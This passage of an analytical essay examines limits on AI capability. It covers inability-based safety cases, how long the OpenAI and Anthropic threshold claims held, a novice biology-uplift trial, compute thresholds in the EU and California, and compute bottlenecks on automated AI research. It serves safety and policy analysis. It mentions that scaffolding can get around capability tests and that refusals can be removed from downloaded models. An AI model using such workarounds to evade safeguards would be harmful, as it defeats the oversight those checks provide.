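The proxy task is a requirement estimate. The last step, which rules out workarounds, is hard to defend because outsiders keep improving *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools or split a problem into parts. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for instance by testing whether the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

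The people who formalised inability arguments expected the limits behind them to be temporary. One assessment rated these arguments "strong" as evidence but "weak" in scalability, since a system able to do half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones could not.

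OpenAI made an argument of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Its researchers first trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the fifth step has to hold indefinitely, whatever training or scaffolding others add.

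### How long "this model cannot" lasted

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not determined that the model is far enough below it. The date of new safeguards therefore shows when an inability argument failed, which may be well before a model becomes dangerous.

In February 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stricter protections it calls ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but warned that its next models might. Three months later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would have them, though the company had still not determined whether the model required them. In one of the company's trials, people who planned a biological attack on paper averaged 63% with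 Claude Opus 4's help and 25% with only the internet.

OpenAI made the same change almost as quickly. In April 2025 it rated o3 below "High" in biology. In July it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High", though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, extended this to hacking. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The next threshold, "Critical", includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence on August 7 suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have reached it.

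The lifetimes in the table start in the month each company first published thresholds of this kind. Both companies have since reworded their thresholds, so the lifetimes are approximate.

| Claim | Thresholds first published | Developer could no longer rule it out | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models cannot seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction | September 2023 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 20 months |
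| OpenAI: models are below "High" in biology | December 2023 | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 19 months |
| OpenAI: models are below "High" in hacking | December 2023 | February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 months |
| OpenAI: models are below "Critical" in hacking | December 2023 | August 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 32 months |

An inability argument covers one model for a limited time, and the companies' arguments may all have been sound when they made them. But the arguments were a poor basis for planning, because in both biology cases only three months passed between the company's last statement that a model lacked the capability and its first statement that it could not rule the capability out. Anthropic had protections ready for Claude Opus 4 because it had expected its inability argument to fail soon.

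When a company can no longer argue that its model is incapable of one kind of harm, it usually argues that the model is incapable of a greater one. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. When it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for ASL-4. Each time a company changes its argument in this way, its safeguards have to prevent more kinds of harm.

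The most disputed claim concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged this risk to be low, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used its models. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

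Anthropic's next report, in August, described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling, which was roughly the rate the company used as an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it "plausible" that it had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

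METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This is therefore the most likely case of a developer publishing an inability claim that was already false. The capability is also the hardest of these to test with proxy tasks, because it concerns a whole company's rate of progress.

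### Laboratory skill

A model that knows a lot of biology can't do the laboratory work for its user. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that weapons programmes had often failed for lack of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. If that is right, a chatbot's advice should be of limited use to a novice.

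Early experiments tested only written work. In January 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biologists and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher on accuracy than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Later models helped much more with this kind of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people worked on eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 came from science and engineering and could program. Participants with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without.

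The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial run from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with no instruction apart from training in safety and in using language models. They worked on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus, and the staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

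The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any single task, though the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

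With so few successes, the trial could not measure AI's effect on the main result precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

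A later statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also got further, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. So AI probably helped, but modestly.

The limit therefore held in this trial, but partly for a different reason from the one people usually give. On one of the central tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake of knowledge that better models should make less often. More than half of the people without AI could do the cell task, which experts had expected to be hard because it requires tacit skill. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, so video can evidently convey some skills that are hard to describe in words.

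The trial also helps to interpret the companies' 2025 decisions. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o3, with some safety filters turned off, and they could also use GPT-5 in the last two weeks. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. If the model gave novices only modest practical help, the company acted before the danger arose, as its policy intended.

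These results are weak evidence about people with laboratory training, who can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The trial also provided a laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Automated laboratories could eventually make the user's manual skill less important, although general-purpose robots still lack the dexterity for such work.

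### Compute thresholds

Some laws are based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities require very large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

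In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds on the grounds that compute is easy to measure, can be estimated before training starts, and generally rises with capability. A high threshold also spares small developers the paperwork. Heim and Koessler recommended using a threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination.

Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

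Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, developers could reproduce the capability with 10²⁵ FLOP after 1.3 to 3.3 years, and the new model would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

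Capable models have already appeared below the EU's line. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V3 outperformed on most tests. A month later DeepSeek used V3 as the basis for R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. By the same formula, Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest Qwen3 model about 4.8 × 10²⁴. These were among the best open-weight models of 2025, and on these estimates the EU's presumption did not apply to any of them. The European Commission can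 designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

Supporters can reply that the threshold only has to cover the first model with a new capability, which is usually one of the largest. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as the EU's threshold and five times as much as California's. Regulators would then learn about a dangerous capability before smaller models had it. But they would have little warning, because models small enough to run on a gaming card have trailed the best by only 6 to 12 months.

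A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as spending grows. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators will have to raise the threshold if they want to keep examining only the few most advanced models, or lower it if they want to keep track of a particular dangerous capability. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and a California agency must review that state's definitions every year from 2027. Neither threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer questions, which has become a major source of capability in reasoning models.

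Proposals to stop the development of superintelligence depend more heavily on the limit. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects such AI to be catastrophic, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their top speed need about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size would make slow progress with present methods. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, a cluster that started two years later could get the same result in about seven months. To address this, the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training.

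Compute thresholds still work reasonably well for choosing which models to examine first, but they offer little assurance about the models below them, and that assurance shrinks every year.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

AI that does AI research could help build a successor that is better at research, and so on. This process is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy record an early objection to it, that current systems improve mainly by training on more data, which does not look like a way for a system to improve itself. A more recent objection is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

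Economists analyse such questions with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one resource can replace another. Let *C* be the chips available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, human and automated, each equal to 1 at the start. If both matter equally, a standard formula for the speed of progress is

speed = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The table shows what happens if the chips stay fixed and AI multiplies the labour.

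| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.6 | 36 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the shortage of chips prevents any amount of extra labour from more than doubling the speed. At 0.83, the maximum speed is sixteen times as high, so small errors in the estimated elasticity greatly change the maximum.

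Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor in 2025, using the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity was about 2.6 if useful experiments can be of any size, but close to zero if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models. The same data could therefore mean that a shortage of compute wouldn't slow AI progress at all or that it would stop progress completely, depending on how large experiments need to be.

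Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued the same year that chips would probably not stop an acceleration early. He reasoned that more capable researchers could plan experiments better and learn more from small ones, and that the same chips could run more experiments as algorithms became more efficient. He favoured elasticities only slightly below one, which imply a high ceiling.

Two other 2025 papers examined which discoveries had needed large experiments. Peter Barnett, who worked on the draft treaty, listed 36 improvements in training methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100s. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain since 2012 came from a few changes, above all the move to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with model size.

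These results are compatible because Barnett counted improvements without weighting them by importance. Small experiments may be enough to identify most useful ideas but not the few that matter most. Someone still has to notice that an idea with a slight advantage in a small model will have a large one in a big model.

Some of the labour may also be hard to speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled research in which work other than coding is a bottleneck. If coding takes half of researchers' time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can only double output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

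### Research speed in 2026

OpenAI's figures for autumn 2026 show that the supply of automated labour is growing fast. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole increase. Success varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that agents failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code.

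In October, the median researcher's agents did $2,400 worth of work a day at list prices. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and said people had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. One had "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage.

These figures measure the labour in the formula, not how well labour can replace chips. In September OpenAI called compute "another gating factor" that might become more important as other obstacles disappeared. It also reported that after it restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. They apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarce.

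The most direct evidence about the speed of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most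 of the evidence METR found most informative.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Two days earlier, O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argued that faster coding only shifts the bottleneck to chips, because every new idea still needs time on a cluster. O'Shei's title calls this limit physical, but it is an engineering limit, and companies are spending heavily to raise it.

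METR's result counts against an elasticity near zero, at which more labour alone would have produced no acceleration, but it doesn't settle much else. If AI assistance explained the whole 1.9-fold increase, the formula would require about nineteen times the original labour at an elasticity of 0.5, but only four times at 0.83. According to O'Shei, Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them twelve times as productive, which would suggest an elasticity of roughly 0.55 and a ceiling not far above the present speed. But such reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

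Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout this period, so nobody has yet observed what automated researchers can do with a fixed supply of chips. The next year or two should narrow the possibilities. If Anthropic's progress reached four times its old rate without faster growth in compute, that would rule out a strong compute bottleneck. If it stayed near twice the old rate while agents took over most of the remaining research tasks, the case for a bottleneck would be much stronger.

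## How should a new argument from a limit be judged?

Companies and governments cannot wait to find out whether a shortage of chips will hold back automated research. They have to judge the argument now, as funders once had to judge arguments about translation and speech. Five questions help, and each comes from a case in which the answer made a difference:

1. *Is the limit physical, a shortage of something, or a missing method?* Heat has kept processor clocks from even doubling in twenty years. Shortages usually ease at a rate that someone can measure. Missing methods are the hardest to date: in 2014 Coulom thought Go might take ten more years, and it took two.
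2. *Which method does the requirement estimate assume?* A Go computer that searched like Deep Blue really would have needed a year and a half per move, but AlphaGo searched differently.
3. *How fast is the gap closing, from both sides?* People who watched only the hardware would have expected GPT-3's abilities to stay in data centres for many years, but smaller models brought them to laptops in under three.
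4. *Is anyone paying for a workaround?* Chipmakers had every reason to get more out of their 193-nanometre lasers, and they did. After ALPAC's report, few American funders would pay for research on machine translation.
5. *Does the claim include a date and an observation that would refute it?* Moravec's 1976 forecast did, but Minsky and Papert's opinion that extra layers were sterile did not.

The second question deserves the most time, because many of the calculations that misled people were correct for the method they assumed.

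### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, an expert on quantization, recalls in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that he left that research in August 2024, partly because it was hitting diminishing returns. In December 2025 he made a similar argument about AI as a whole in the essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do whatever people can.

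Dettmers starts from the fact that a chip has to move data to where it does the arithmetic. Moving data further takes more time and energy, so shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of memory. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to keep it busy. He argues from this that chips, and then AI, are close to the end of their improvement.

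| Premise | Kind of limit | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data limits computing more than arithmetic does | Partly physical | Holds |
| Each equal step of progress takes several times the resources of the last | Shortage | Holds only while methods stay the same |
| Chips stopped offering more performance for the money around 2018 | Shortage | False |
| Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027 | Missing method | Not so far |
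| Scaling has one or two years left | Shortage | Not so far |
| The transformer is close to the best possible design | Missing method | Untested |
| AGI must include physical work, and training data for robots costs too much | Definition and shortage | Holds so far |

The evidence about memory favours Dettmers. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, though the widest error ranges overlap. Manufacturers have kept up by buying more memory. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. But those chips already took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. They can't take a much larger share, so further growth depends on making more or better memory.

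Dettmers's claim about chips is wrong. Performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and was 91% higher for chips sold in 2025 than for those sold in 2024. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as its A100 from 2020. Dettmers attributes the gains since 2018 to features that manufacturers can add only once, such as arithmetic with fewer bits. But Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't raise its measure of performance.

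The improvement comes in bursts. It was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and someone who looked only at that period could easily have concluded that progress was over. The figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets, which a chip will not reach if it is often waiting for data from memory.

Racks are also still improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year in which the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

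Dettmers is more persuasive about money. He argues that better chips used to offset the rising cost of scaling but no longer do. OpenAI's growth partly supports him. The company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold each year. More efficient hardware therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.3 a year, and the rest came from building more capacity.

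The first of Dettmers's "one, maybe two more years" is now over, and scaling has not stopped. Epoch AI sees some signs that the growth of new computing capacity is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in large numbers. The obstacles Dettmers describes are mostly costs, although he says further improvements will become "physically infeasible".

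He also gives too little weight to falling resource requirements. Suppose each equal improvement takes ten times the resources of the last. If costs fell five- to tenfold a year, as prices did in *The Price of Progress*, then after 12 to 17 months the next improvement would cost no more than the last one did. Those prices are for running models, and training costs may fall at a different rate. Still, exponentially rising costs do not stop steady progress if better methods and hardware also reduce them exponentially.

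### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later with "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his main points. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers could bring further gains. The models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the newest chips and largest clusters.

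The 20% figure is about right for at least one of Fu's examples. Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's announcement that each chip training its largest Llama 4 model did 390 trillion operations a second, while an H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion at the 8-bit precision Meta used.

But using all of this spare capacity would give only a one-time fivefold gain, and the compute in the largest training runs has been growing by about that much every year. Dettmers's first premise also predicts some of the low utilisation, since a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Better software can shorten the wait, but nobody expects utilisation to reach 100%.

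Fu's point about older hardware has held up better. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and models continued to improve quickly in 2026. Training methods also changed, so this doesn't prove that the larger data centres caused the improvement.

Fu and Dettmers disagree less about present AI than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both appeared in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*. According to the episode notes, Fu thought agents could already help write the specialised chip code he regarded as the hardest test. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. He also wrote that month that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

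Dettmers can hold both views because his definition of AGI includes physical work. The definition makes his conclusion easier to defend but nearly useless as a safety assurance, because hacking and automated AI research, two of the capabilities that developers watch most closely, do not require a robot. An AI system that could break into any computer and run a research laboratory's experiments, but could not fold a shirt, would not count as AGI under his definition.

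His essay does better than most on the fifth question. "Never" has no deadline, but by the end of 2027 anyone will be able to check the dates he gives for racks and scaling. Readers can also check his claim about performance per dollar against Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### An expiry date for a safety claim

When a safety claim depends on a shortage, the person making it can estimate when the shortage will end. Suppose that in December 2026 a bank regulator tests an AI agent that can break into a typical small bank, using $1 million worth of computing for each successful attack. The regulator believes that the criminals it worries about would spend at most $10,000. It decides that banks can do without an expensive new defence for now, because an attack costs 100 times the most those criminals would spend.

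If the cost of the attack falls by a factor of *r* each year, the shortfall disappears after log(100) ÷ log(*r*) years. This is the gap-closing formula, with a single price that reflects improvements in both methods and hardware.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Shortfall ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improve and methods do not | 1.49-fold | Mid-2038 |
| Slow: low end of *The Price of Progress* | 5-fold | October 2029 |
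| Fast: high end of *The Price of Progress* | 10-fold | December 2028 |
| Steepest fall that Epoch AI measured | 900-fold | August 2027 |

The 2038 date rests on the old mistake of treating the requirement as fixed. Under the slow and fast assumptions, the claim would hold for 24 to 34 months, not much longer than the developers' inability claims did. The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. No one knows where breaking into banks would fall in that range, so the regulator needs measurements as well as a forecast.

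A sensible review date is December 2027. By then the shortfall should be 20-fold under the slow assumption and 10-fold under the fast one, so the regulator can see which assumption is closer and recalculate the expiry date. If the regulator has done nothing by then, the claim should lapse automatically.

For a warning measurement, the regulator could have testers attack a copy of a bank's network every three months and record the lowest cost at which any available model succeeds. They should try new tools and ways of splitting up the task, since attackers will. If the defence takes six months to install, up to nine months can pass between the last reassuring test and a working defence. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it drops 5.6-fold in that time. Banks should therefore start installing the defence as soon as a test shows a shortfall of less than sixfold.

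This schedule would fail if costs fell 900-fold a year. The first test, in March 2027, would show an 18-fold shortfall. Even if the banks started work that day, they would finish in September, a month too late. If the regulator thinks such a steep fall is plausible, the banks need to have the defence ready from the start.

The regulator may also be counting on AI companies to refuse requests to attack banks. That protection will end separately, once criminals can download a capable enough model and remove its refusals. Epoch AI found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

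### The costs of being wrong

If the regulator wrongly believes that the shortage still protects the banks, the banks will have no defence when the first attack comes. If it wrongly expects an attack soon, they will pay for the defence earlier than necessary. If the defence costs a bank $2 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%.

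The defence would be justified even if the forecast probability of an attack were as low as the 2.3% that superforecasters gave the mathematics gold medal. So even if a sceptic is right that an attack is unlikely, that isn't a good reason for the bank to wait.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about superintelligence, makes a similar point about public decisions. He knows of no sceptical argument strong enough to rule superintelligence out, and thinks this should strongly influence what societies do. He adds that the best of these arguments give reasons to doubt how fast and how far AI will advance, but not that it will advance.

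False alarms also do harm. The banks could have spent the money on other protection, and they may ignore the regulator's next warning. People can also treat one missed date as proof that the danger was imaginary. Since a small enough chance of a large enough disaster could seem to justify any expense, it makes sense to begin with precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as the quarterly test.

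Wrongly predicting that AI will soon be able to do something is sometimes the more dangerous mistake. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have too few. Similarly, a developer might put off work on controlling its models because it expects a future AI system to do that work. If that system arrives late, the developer will have gone without a precaution in the meantime. To judge which error is worse, it helps to ask what people would stop doing if they believed the claim.

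### What a base rate can support

The record may exaggerate how often limits are overcome, because people mostly repeat the claims that failed. Suppose critics make 200 claims that something will not happen within ten years, and half are right. If later writers quote 50 of the wrong claims and only 5 of the right ones, 91% of the quoted claims will be wrong.

Scoring whole documents avoids part of this bias. In the papers by Dreyfus and Lighthill, 20 of the 21 limits caused delays, and 19 of the 21 capabilities have since arrived. These figures suggest that a limit identified today will probably cause a delay, and that the delay will probably end. They don't show how long the delay will last, and the 19 successes are not independent.

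Defenders of a new limit can also rightly object that overcoming earlier limits does not show that this one will be overcome. The methods that solved Go, for example, do not give a robot a sense of touch. Armstrong and colleagues note that forecasts based on similar past cases have proved more accurate in at least some fields, but that forecasters rarely justify their choice of cases beyond a general resemblance.

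The choice of comparison matters for Dettmers's essay because putting the whole essay in either group would misjudge half of it. His claim that scaling is becoming too expensive resembles Lohn and Musser's forecast about the growth of compute, which was right. His conclusion about what AI will never do is more like Pierce's claim that a dictation machine would need a native speaker's intelligence.

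Williams points out that extraordinary changes rarely happen, and this base rate favours the sceptics. It is compatible with the record of limits being overcome, because a machine can gain a capability without transforming society. Cautious forecasters have recently been too pessimistic about benchmarks but mostly right about employment.

A base rate from past arguments can provide a starting probability, and it is a good reason to doubt any premise that no other method exists. It cannot show which workaround will succeed or when, and it is no reason to expect a law of nature or a theorem to fail. It should count for less as direct measurements come in. Suppose the record suggests an even chance that a shortage will end within five years, and a test then finds that the shortage has not eased for a year. If that result is three times as likely for a shortage that will last more than five years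 as for one that will end sooner, the chance that it will end within five years falls to one in four.
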